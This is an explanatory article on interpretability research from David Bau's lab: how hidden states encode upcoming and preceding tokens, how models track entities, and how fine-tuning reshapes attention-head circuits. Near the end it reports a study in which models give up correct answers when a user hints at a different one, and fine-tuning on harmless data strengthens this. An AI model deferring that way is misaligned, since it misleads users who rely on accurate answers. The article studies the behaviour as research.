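# David Bau's lab on entity tracking, lookahead and token-level mechanisms in language models

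## The questions the lab asked and the tools it used

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Engineers train the program instead of writing its rules by hand. They adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts well how a large body of text continues. The trained program can answer questions and translate, but nobody can tell how by looking at the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by studying what the parts of a trained model do. David Bau's lab at Northeastern University in Boston works in this field.

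Bau came to Northeastern in 2022, after many years as a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, a doctorate at MIT and a postdoctoral year at Harvard, according to his curriculum vitae, Bau Lab's *David Bau, Ph.D*. Three of his doctoral students led the studies of how models handle tokens, the units of text (often pieces of words) that a model reads and writes. Koyena Pal, and later Sheridan Feucht, asked what can be learned from a single internal state of a model about the tokens before and after it. Nikhil Prakash asked how a model finds the right person or object when a text has mentioned several. Feucht then asked how a model copies a word or name that spans several tokens. Byron Wallace, also at Northeastern, co-wrote the papers that Pal and Feucht led in this line. Prakash wrote his with Tamar Rott Shaham, Yonatan Belinkov and others, according to the publication list in Bau Lab's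 *David Bau*.

In *Opening AI's Black Box*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bau explained why he thinks such mechanisms matter. He argued that machine learning has produced software that the usual methods of computer science cannot check. Programmers can find and change the faulty line in an ordinary program, but for a trained model they have only statistical tests that treat it as a black box. He likened the problem to controlling "the mechanisms of a tomato". The tomato is a product of evolution, as the model is of training, and anyone who wants to improve either has to reverse-engineer it first.

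At a more basic level, Bau also asked whether knowing a fact corresponds to anything physical inside a neural network, or whether the knowledge is spread over all the neurons at once. People talk as though a person either knows where the Eiffel Tower is or doesn't. Bau granted that many researchers expect a network's knowledge to be spread out. But he had seen particular functions located in particular places in image generators, and he wanted to know whether large language models were organised in a similar way.

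### From a sentence to a prediction

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an openly available language model with about six billion weights. One example in the paper is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New", then "York", then "City".

The model first splits the text into tokens. If each word here is one token, there are six, but a word is often split into several. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "patrolling", which Llama-2-7b receives as "pat" and "rolling". Neither piece has a meaning related to patrols, so the model has to turn such fragments internally into something that behaves like a word.

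Next the model replaces each token with a vector, which in GPT-J is a list of 4,096 numbers. The six vectors then pass through 28 layers, each of which revises all six. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer, so the example sentence produces 6 × 28 = 168 hidden states. The vector at "Garden" initially represents only that token, but after a few layers it also reflects the words before it.

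Attention heads make this possible. Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, typically has a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately, and a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. At "Garden", a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The model then adds this information to the hidden state at "Garden". Because heads can't use later positions, "Garden" can draw on "Madison" but not on "located".

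After the last layer, a component called the decoder takes the hidden state at the final token, "in", and converts it into a probability for each of the 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. Pal and colleagues write the whole computation as

G(x) = D(b_L(… b_2(b_1(E(x))) …))

where x is the sequence of tokens, E turns tokens into vectors, b_1 to b_L are the layers and D is the decoder. In the simplest procedure the model picks the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs again. "New York City" thus takes three runs. Training follows the same pattern, since it scores the model at each position on how much probability it gave to the one token that came next. Nothing in that score asks directly for a plan that reaches further ahead.

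### What a probe, a patch and an ablation can show

A researcher can learn very little from looking at 4,096 numbers, so the lab's studies rely on three kinds of indirect evidence. Each kind supports a different sort of claim, and much of the disagreement over results in this field is about which kind a study has.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Suppose someone wants to know whether the hidden state at "Garden" contains the city where the building stands. They run the model on thousands of sentences about different venues, save the hidden state at the end of each venue's name, and label each one with the correct city. Then they train a small classifier, which has a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c for each city c. It computes the score w_c · h + b_c from the hidden state h and picks the city with the highest score. If it does well on venues that weren't in its training data, the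 hidden state contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A probe can establish little beyond whether the information is present, and the syllabus for the lab's spring 2026 course (Northeastern University, 2026) lists the question "Is the information there?" under the week on probes.

Finding information with a probe does not show whether the model uses it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Bau co-wrote, describes how probing spread in the late 2010s and why confidence in it fell. Probes give many false positives, because something in a hidden state may correlate with a concept but play no part in the model's answer. A probe may also learn the task from its own training data instead of reading the answer off the model. And the researcher must choose the labels beforehand, as the Bau Lab notes in a course chapter,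 so a probe for cities can find only cities. A probe's failure to find information is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because the model may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

Activation patching tests whether an internal activation causally affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and lets the computation finish. In the example below, the second prompt is "Wembley Stadium is located in", and the probabilities are invented for illustration.

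| Run | Probability of "New" | Probability of "London" |
|---|---|---|
| Madison Square Garden prompt, untouched | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Wembley Stadium prompt, untouched | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Madison Square Garden prompt, with the layer-10 state from "Stadium" at "Garden" | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Madison Square Garden prompt, with the layer-10 state from the Wembley prompt's "is" at "is" | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a swap as the value of some measure in the normal run minus its value after the swap. If the measure is the probability of "New", the swap at "Garden" has an indirect effect of 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the swap at "is" has an indirect effect of 0.01. So at layer 10 of this imaginary model, the information that determines the city is at the end of the venue's name and has not yet moved to the next word.

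The "London" column matters as much as the "New" column because a fall in "New" alone could just mean that the swap broke something. Bau made this point in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, where he compared most such interventions to sticking probes into a brain at random and hoping the patient will smell bananas. Damage is a poor explanation when the model instead switches to the one answer that the swapped-in activation would predict.

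Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here ask for the location of a venue, so a component that represents "the answer should be a place" does the same thing in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing. Patching is also informative only when the replaced part is small. If a researcher replaces the hidden states at every position after some layer, the output has to match the second prompt's output exactly, because everything the later layers receive now comes from the second prompt.

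Researchers use ablation to test whether a model can do without a component. They remove the component's contribution and measure the change in performance. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero. Mueller and colleagues regard this as hard to justify, since zero has no special meaning inside a network and may be a value the later layers never normally receive. Replacing the output with its average over many texts is better, because it removes whatever was specific to this sentence and gives the rest of the model a more typical input. Suppose one attention head carries information from "Garden" to "in". If replacing that head's output with its average cuts the probability of "New" from 0.80 to 0.30 (invented figures again), the model needed the head for this sentence.

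Even so, a component can be needed for a task without being responsible for it. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make a model worse at choosing "is" over "are" after "dog", though the neuron has no general role in grammar. It is just as easy to overlook a component that matters, because when researchers knock out one attention head, other heads sometimes compensate.

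Researchers combine patching and ablation to try to assemble a circuit, which *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines as the minimal part of a model's computation that carries out a specific task. A hypothetical circuit for the running sentence has heads that gather "Madison" and "Square" at "Garden", an MLP that supplies the city, and a head that brings the city to "in". Researchers usually check a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the original performance remains, which is called faithfulness. A circuit should also be small, because the whole model is perfectly faithful but doesn't show which parts carry out the task.

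These experiments require access to a model's internals, so the lab studies models whose weights anyone can download. It has also written software for running them. Since 2024 Bau has directed the National Deep Inference Fabric, a $9 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation that lets researchers run such experiments on very large models through a shared service.

### What researchers took a hidden state to be

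When Pal began, the most familiar way to examine a hidden state was the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger had published in 2020. The decoder is normally applied only to the output of the last layer, but hidden states at earlier layers have the same length, so one can apply the decoder to those as well and see which token comes out. Doing this for every layer and position gives a grid of words. In the early layers, the words are mostly poor guesses at what comes next, and they improve with depth until they match the model's actual output.

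In some models the lens produces nonsense for most of the lower layers. The tuned lens, from early 2023, fixes this with a small learned correction for each layer, trained to bring the decoded guess as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Both tools encouraged the view that a hidden state is a draft of the next token, which the layers revise. As Pal described the limitation in the interview, the lens may show "New" at the word "in", but not whether "York" or "Jersey" will follow.

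There were reasons to suspect that a hidden state holds information about more than the next token. Later positions read it through the attention heads, so it can be useful for much more than the next prediction. The interview's host, Nathan Labenz, also mentioned that models choose correctly between "a" and "an", which is difficult without some information about the noun to come.

In earlier work from the lab, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues used a variant of patching to find where a model retrieves facts. They ran a factual prompt, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's name so that the model lost the answer. They then restored individual hidden states from the first run to see which brought the answer back. Middle-layer states at the subject's last token were especially effective, and the team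 went on to change facts by editing the weights of an MLP in that region. Mueller and colleagues, citing later work by Hase and colleagues (2023), caution that the place where such tracing locates a fact is not always the best place to edit it.

That caution concerns editing and doesn't undermine the finding about the last token. In the running sentence, the last token of the subject is "Garden" and the next token is "is". A lens that worked perfectly at "Garden" would show "is" and nothing about New York. Yet according to the 2022 account, the model has already retrieved facts about the arena at "Garden", three positions before it has to name the city.

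## 2023 to 2024: What one hidden state reveals about the tokens around it

Pal and colleagues tested how much of the upcoming text they could recover from one hidden state. They took the state at the last token of a passage, such as "in" in "Madison Square Garden is located in", and numbered the tokens after it from zero. N = 0 is the next token, "New", which the logit lens and tuned lens were already used to predict. N = 1 is "York", and N = 2 is "City". They tested up to N = 3.

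### Four ways to read ahead

Their simplest method uses a learned matrix to map the hidden state linearly to a score for each token in GPT-J's vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. A second linear map predicts the hidden state GPT-J will have after its last layer at the later position, and GPT-J's own decoder turns that state into a token. For N = 1, this map takes the state at "in" and estimates the state from which the model will predict "York". The team trained a separate map for every layer and every value of N.

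The other two methods use patching. In the fixed-prompt version, the researchers run GPT-J on one of four generic phrases, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replace the state at its last token with the state from "in" at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run. Nothing in the phrase mentions or implies New York, so a shift in the output towards "New York City" suggests that the transplanted state carries the information.

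If this fails, the phrase may just be a poor one for the purpose. So in the fourth method the team replaced the words of the phrase with ten vectors, called a soft prompt, and trained those vectors while leaving GPT-J's weights alone. The training minimises

KL(q ; p)

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here p is GPT-J's prediction for token N in the original passage. To get q, the team ran GPT-J on the ten prompt vectors followed by the N real tokens that came after "in". At one chosen layer, they replaced the state at the tenth vector with the state from "in". The main results come from prompts trained for N = 1, one per layer. These also worked well at N = 2 and N = 3, but prompts trained for more distant tokens did badly at N = 1.

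The team used data from the Pile, the text collection on which GPT-J was trained. They sampled 100,000 tokens to train the linear maps, used 10,000 of them for the soft prompts, and tested everything on another 1,000, with about 500 tokens of preceding text on average. They kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. They measured accuracy as agreement with GPT-J's own top prediction.

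At N = 1, the learned prompt reached just over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline built from counts of token pairs in 900,000 documents. The learned prompt did best at the middle layers, around layer 14 of 28, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaks at the last layer. The table gives accuracy at layer 14 for N = 1, by the kind of token whose hidden state the team read.

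| Token whose state was read | Share of test set | Linear map to vocabulary | Linear map to hidden state | Fixed prompt | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than 4 characters | 57.8% | 26.5% | 24.9% | 21.8% | 46.9% |
| 4 characters or longer | 42.2% | 23.9% | 24.4% | 18.0% | 52.1% |
| Lowercase, after a space | 42% | 26.4% | 20.8% | 19.2% | 51.9% |
| Lowercase, no space before it | 12% | 21.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% | 32.5% |
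| Uppercase, no space before it | 2.4% | 29.2% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% |

The learned prompt does worse than the linear maps only in the last row, which covers about 24 test tokens. Its accuracy rises sharply with the model's confidence in its next-token prediction, from 26% where confidence was below 30%, to 57% and 77% in the two middle bands, and 95% where confidence was above 90%.

Accuracy on multi-token names was 44%, 42% and 37% for N = 1, 2 and 3, about the same as elsewhere or slightly lower. This suggests the method does not work mainly inside long names, where the first piece could reveal the rest.

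Pal and colleagues used the learned prompt to build a visual tool, the Future Lens, which displays up to four upcoming tokens for every layer and position. For the text "Marty McFly from", the early layers at "from" yield places such as Australia or Boston, and a late layer yields "Back to the Future". At the "y" of "Marty", several layers yield the surname "McDonough".

### Why 48% is not evidence of a plan

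When GPT-J predicts "York" in the learned-prompt method, it has already received "New", which makes "York" an easy guess whatever the hidden state contains. At N = 3, it has received three real tokens. This probably helps explain why accuracy falls so little with distance.

The supplied token can't fully explain the result, because the fixed prompt receives the same token and hidden state but gets only about a fifth of cases right at layer 14. Training the prompt therefore improves accuracy a great deal. It may do this by bringing out what the state contains, or by making GPT-J better at predicting text from the Pile in general. Running the learned prompt with the word "New" and a hidden state from an unrelated passage would distinguish between these explanations. The bigram baseline is a rough substitute for that test, since pair counts predict text much less well than GPT-J does.

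The two linear maps are a cleaner test because they receive only the hidden state. At layer 14 they reach about 25%, only slightly above the bigram baseline. They may understate how much information the hidden state contains, though. The map to the vocabulary has about 206 million parameters to fit from 100,000 examples, and a weighted sum may be the wrong way to extract the information.

GPT-J also keeps processing the transplanted state. After a swap at layer 14, the state passes through fourteen more layers, and attention heads at later positions can read it. When the researchers copy the state at "in", it might represent only "the location of Madison Square Garden", and the later layers could then work out "York". The experiment shows that the state contains information from which GPT-J can produce later tokens, but not that GPT-J prepared the information for that use, and Pal and colleagues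 did not call their result planning. They also tested only one model, on English text, at positions where it already predicted the next token correctly, which are likely to be the more predictable ones.

### Preparation or by-product

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two explanations for results like this one. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position that is no use there but will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too. The running example fits breadcrumbs easily because GPT-J needs to represent the city at "in" to predict "New", and the same information is enough to predict "York".

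During training, an error at position j normally changes the weights through both the computation at j and the computations at earlier positions whose states the attention heads read at j. Only the second route can reward a model for preparing information for later positions. Wu and colleagues trained models with that route blocked, which they called myopic training, and measured how much worse the resulting models were.

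They first checked the method on an artificial task that requires preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and must return sometimes x_n and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number isn't needed at that position, but a small network can't compute all ten sines at once later. Ordinary training produced models that computed the sine early, and a linear probe could read it from the first layer's output. In one setting, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

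On real text, the difference nearly disappeared. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better). A version that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. So the model keeps most of the benefit of earlier text even when training doesn't reward preparing for later tokens. In the Pythia family of models, tested up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap grew with model size. Those runs started from already trained models, though, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what the models had already learned.

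Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested the Future Lens result more directly. They trained linear maps on Google's Gemma 2 to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. They also split its hidden states into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained so that only a few features are active at once. They removed each feature's contribution at one position and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on all later ones. A feature that mostly affects later predictions looks like pre-caching.

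If lookahead came from pre-caching, the linear maps should rely on those features most. Rofin and colleagues instead found a negative correlation at every distance, which they took as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. This is good evidence about ordinary text, but a linear map trained on a broad sample will pick up whatever helps on average and could easily miss preparation that occurs only in special cases. Pre-caching is also sometimes important. In the same paper, tiny models trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2.

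### Rhymes and articles

Rhyming verse is one such special case, since a poet who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may have left no room for it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found internal features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "powerful habit", and the words before the rhyme changed too.

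This is a different kind of evidence from Future Lens, because the researchers changed the supposed plan and the text changed accordingly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that only causal evidence should count as evidence of planning. They require that a representation cause the model both to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that allow for it (backward planning). Being able to decode a future token is not enough, because a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable many tokens ahead without planning anything. They also give an example very close to the Madison Square Garden one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" at the word "Texas" and may need that representation to say "Austin" later, but the representation almost certainly isn't why the model says "is" in between.

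The choice between "a" and "an", which Labenz had raised with Pal and Bau, does meet their standard in some models. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the planned word is "accountant" and the next word should be "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models that usually got it wrong.

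Their results on couplets were weaker. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for one rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%. But the new second line didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the old one did, so they found little backward planning.

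Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They objected that the Anthropic study rested on a few examples from one closed model, so they tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen-3. For two rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they computed the average difference between the hidden states at the ends of first lines, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at one token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. To test for backward planning, the team deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in that word again. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

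The two tests measure different things, which may account for much of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test would detect even a slight lean towards the rhyme in the remaining words. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the altered rhyme features in place, and these could easily mask a slight lean. Together, the results suggest that the models adjust the words before a rhyme somewhat, but seldom build a whole line around it. Both teams found more planning in larger models, and all the open models they used are far less capable than the leading ones of late 2026.

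How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in models trained on text from a formal grammar, internal computation related mainly to the next few tokens, while in models trained to find paths it carried information about much later ones. Probes can be useful for prediction without settling these questions. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the intermediate steps of reasoning models that predicted the model's most likely later behaviour with 64% to 91% accuracy.

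### How the pieces of a word fade

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) mostly examines what a hidden state reveals about earlier tokens, whereas Future Lens examines what it reveals about later ones. Previous work had suggested that a model assembles the meaning of a word split into several tokens, such as "patrolling", at the last token. The obvious guess was that the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" also stores a record of "Star".

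To check this, the team trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens from the Pile. Each probe used a hidden state from one layer to predict the token at a fixed offset: three, two or one places back, the current token, or the next one. The team then tested the probes on factual sentences that the models completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama-2-7b.

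The guess was wrong. The probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject's name. There was no such drop at other tokens. In both models, the same thing happened at the last tokens of multi-token words and names in Wikipedia articles. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and interpret it as a sign of the model combining the pieces into one unit of meaning.

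They also tested some simpler explanations. Accuracy dropped much less on the first and middle tokens of names, where the probes should also have failed if they had just seen too few names in training. When the subject was a single token, the probes still recovered the preceding token nearly 100% of the time.

"Erasure" may still be too strong a word. The probes were trained on how hidden states usually represent nearby tokens. If the state at "Wars" represents the whole film title, it may still encode the spelling in a form the probes can't decode. The team also did not intervene on the hidden states, so the result can't show that the loss has a function in the model. Feucht's later work on concept induction heads, which builds on this paper and Future Lens, examines how models copy such multi-token units.

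### Listing a model's implicit vocabulary

If erasure marks the end of a unit, one could use it to find the units. Feucht and colleagues scored any run of tokens by how much the probes' probability for the correct token falls between layer 1 and layer 9. For each token in the run, they take the falls for the tokens one and two places back, adding a fall if that earlier token is inside the run and subtracting it if it is outside. They then add the fall for the last token's own identity and divide the total by the number of terms, which is 1 + 2n for a run of n tokens.

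The score is higher for complete units than for parts of them. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If every fall inside the word were 0.8 and every fall for a token before it were 0.1 (invented figures), the whole word would have four positive terms and three negative ones, giving a score of (4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.1) / 7 ≈ 0.41. The fragment "g" + "ary" would score only (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.1) / 5 = −0.02, because the falls for "Cal" would be subtracted.

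To split up a document, the team scored every possible run of tokens and accepted runs from the highest score down, skipping any that overlapped with one already accepted. They did this for 500 documents at a time and averaged the scores of all multi-token runs that appeared more than once. The resulting list estimates the model's implicit vocabulary, the units it processes as words however they are split into tokens.

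On Wikipedia, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, including "North Dakota", "Mediterranean" and "intermittently". Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, compared with 29.7% on text from the Pile. For Llama-3-8b, it found about 900 sequences on Wikipedia, and only 5% were words or names. Recall was very low. The list for Llama-2-7b contained under 2% of the multi-token words and names in the articles, and the one for Llama-3-8b about 0.1% or less. For Llama-2-7b, recall fell to 0.3% or below when the team replaced layer 9 with any of the other four layers it tried.

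Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8b's units are larger. Its token vocabulary is four times the size of Llama-2-7b's, so more ordinary words are single tokens, and the vocabulary list derived for it includes phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". But the list also includes "an unincorpor" and "order of the NK", which are hard to see as units. As the team acknowledges, nobody has an independent record of which sequences a model treats as units, so we can't tell how many of the odd entries are mistakes. The drop in probe accuracy is much better supported than the vocabulary lists derived from it, because it appears in both models and in several kinds of text.

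## 2024 to 2026: How models track entities and what fine-tuning changes

Most texts mention several people or objects, and a model has to keep track of which properties belong to which, a skill called entity tracking. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied this skill with a simple task adapted from a dataset by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster. Each prompt places seven objects in seven boxes labelled with random letters, then asks about one box. If the list includes "The apple is in Box F", the model should continue "Box F contains the" with "apple". Nothing moves between boxes, and guessing among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy.

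The team compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was trained on users' conversations with a chatbot, and Goat-7B on arithmetic problems using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to the weights. Prakash and colleagues made the third, FLoat-7B, by training all the weights on Goat's data. Llama got 66% of the box questions right and Vicuna 67%, but both arithmetic models got 82%, even though arithmetic problems contain no boxes. The arithmetic training had either built a new mechanism or improved one that Llama already had.

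### Finding the circuit

To find Llama's mechanism, the team used path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, whereas path patching changes only what one head passes to another chosen head, or directly to the final prediction. The replacement comes from a prompt with different objects, labels and question. The score for a path is

(p_patch − p_orig) / p_orig

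where p_orig and p_patch are the probabilities of the correct object before and after the swap. A fall from 0.80 to 0.20 (invented figures) gives −0.75. The team used 300 prompts and worked backwards. They found the heads that most directly affected the answer, then the heads that most affected those, and so on.

An attention head can change where a later head attends by altering the query that the later head compares with each earlier position. It can also change what the later head collects by altering the values at those positions.

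The search produced four groups, lettered in order of discovery, and information flows from D to A. Five heads in group D act at the first "F", in "The apple is in Box F", and gather information about that statement. Twenty heads in group C act at the second "F", in the question, and collect the information group D left at the first. Seven heads in group B bring this information from the second "F" to the final token, "the". Forty heads in group A, also at "the", use it in their queries to attend to "apple", and copy the object into the prediction.

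These are the circuit's 72 heads, counting a few more than once because they act at more than one position. The team started with 90 and dropped those that contributed less than 1%. With the outputs of all other heads averaged out, the circuit still scored 66%, the same as the whole model, for a faithfulness of 1.00. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. But the circuit is incomplete. Without group B, the whole model still scored 23% and the circuit only 2%, so other heads must contribute or take over when group B is missing.

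### What the heads pass on

Group B could be passing on the box's label, the object itself or something else. Prakash and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts for which each possibility would lead to a different answer.

The test for position uses two prompts. The first puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X, so the right answer is "document". The second puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asks about Box C. As the model answers the first prompt, activations from the second replace the heads' own. If the heads carry the object, the model should lean towards "computer". If they carry the label "C", it should find no matching box. If they carry a position, it should answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt, which is not the right answer to either prompt.

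Testing every combination of heads this way would take far too long. The team instead used desiderata-based component masking, which learns the combination by gradient descent. It minimises

L = −logit_target + λ Σ(1 − W)

Each head has a weight W, which is 1 if the head keeps its own output and 0 if it receives the replacement. The first term rewards a high score for the target answer, such as "cross", and the second penalises replacing many heads. In the test for position, the method selected 5 of the 7 heads in group B and 14 of the 20 in group C. All 40 heads in group A carried information about the object. The team therefore named group C the Position Detectors, group B the Position Transmitters and group A the Value Fetchers. Group D fitted none of the tests, and the team named it the Structure Readers based only on where its heads attend.

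### What arithmetic training changed

The team then tested the same 72 heads, without adjustment, in the fine-tuned models. They also searched for new circuits in the two arithmetic models and found 175 heads in each. The table gives accuracy on the box task.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads alone | Faithfulness of the 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
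| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Each group of heads did the same job in all four models, so the team concluded that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism. The faithfulness scores of 0.89 and 0.88 make the case look a little stronger than it is, because most of that performance existed before fine-tuning. In Goat, the 72 heads improved by 7 points, from 0.66 to 0.73, which is less than half of the 16-point gain.

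Prakash and colleagues attribute much of the rest to additional heads and describe the larger circuits as roughly supersets of Llama's, but each contains only 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit. The growth from 72 to 175 heads is also hard to interpret, because path patching ranks heads without giving a natural cutoff. The team started with 90 heads in Llama and 200 in each arithmetic model. Pruning removed only 18 from Llama's circuit and 25 from each of the others, so the starting numbers largely determined the final sizes.

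The last column is better evidence for enhancement. Goat's 175 heads score 0.77 in Llama, well above Llama's own full performance, so most of these heads were probably already useful for the task before fine-tuning on arithmetic. The team suspects that Llama also has heads that work against the correct answer, which the ablation removes.

To find which components were responsible for the improvement, the team introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave Goat and Llama the same prompt and replaced the outputs of some of Llama's heads with those of the corresponding heads in Goat. Replacing the Value Fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level, and replacing the Position Transmitters' outputs also raised it substantially. They got similar results with FLoat. The success of these swaps suggests that the models encode this information in similar ways.

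However, the Value Fetchers come last in the chain, so their outputs in Goat already reflect any improvement in Goat's earlier heads. Recovering the whole gain at the Value Fetchers shows that the gain passes through them, but it may start earlier, and the Position Transmitter result suggests that part of it does. Neither result explains why training on arithmetic helps, though both fit Kim and Schuster's finding that models trained on structured data such as code track entities better.

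### Does fine-tuning only enhance?

Llama could already do the box task fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that using such a task favours the finding that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms. They instead chose five kinds of maths problem that their models initially did badly. On number sequences, for example, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 15.7% to 91.5%. They used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection between components, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. During training, the connections changed two to three times as much as the components, which stayed much the same. They concluded that fine-tuning forms a new circuit by changing the connections between existing components.

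This is a real challenge, because Prakash and colleagues compared heads and groups of heads and could have missed rewiring within them. But a component stays in a circuit if any of its connections remains, so connections will usually change more than components regardless of the training. The ratio of two or three to one is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism.

Later comparisons suggest that the effect on circuits depends on the training method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that circuits were about half as large after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning as before it, whereas the circuit in Goat had grown. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports stronger and more varied activity after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better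 and worse answers, had weaker or inconsistent effects.

Prakash and colleagues also argued that if fine-tuning mainly enhances what is already in a model, then safe and unbiased base models would greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing new biases or dangerous behaviour. One harmless skill in one family of models is limited evidence for such a broad claim, as the team partly recognised when they called for work on more tasks and models. Even if they are right about enhancement, strengthening a mechanism that was too weak to matter can itself be dangerous.

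Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user adds something like "I think the answer is B". In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) reversed 69% to 92% of these changes in three of five models by resetting eight attention heads to their outputs without the hint. Resetting random heads reversed at most 8%. Most of the base models already followed such hints in plain text. They seldom did in a chat format, mainly because they seldom gave the right answer even without the hint.

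The team then fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. In the chat format, the model followed hints at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had about the same effect. A final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the models from before and after that stage, each model moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level.

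This supports the idea that fine-tuning works with mechanisms from the base model, but it weakens the safety argument. Harmless training data brought out an unwanted behaviour that testing the base model in chat format would largely have missed. The argument holds only if the base model lacks the mechanism altogether, which is much harder to check than whether it behaves well. The fine-tuning recipe also matters, since two chat models built on the same Llama base differed considerably in how strongly hints affected them.

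### Pointers and addresses

The 2024 study left it unclear what kind of position the heads pass on. In follow-up tests, the team altered the prompt from which they took the position. Patching produced the predicted object 34% to 38% of the time when they had added irrelevant text, but only 25% when they had added an extra box statement at the start. They suspected that the model tracks the order of the object-box pairs rather than the order of the tokens. The low percentages also suggested that position was only part of the mechanism.

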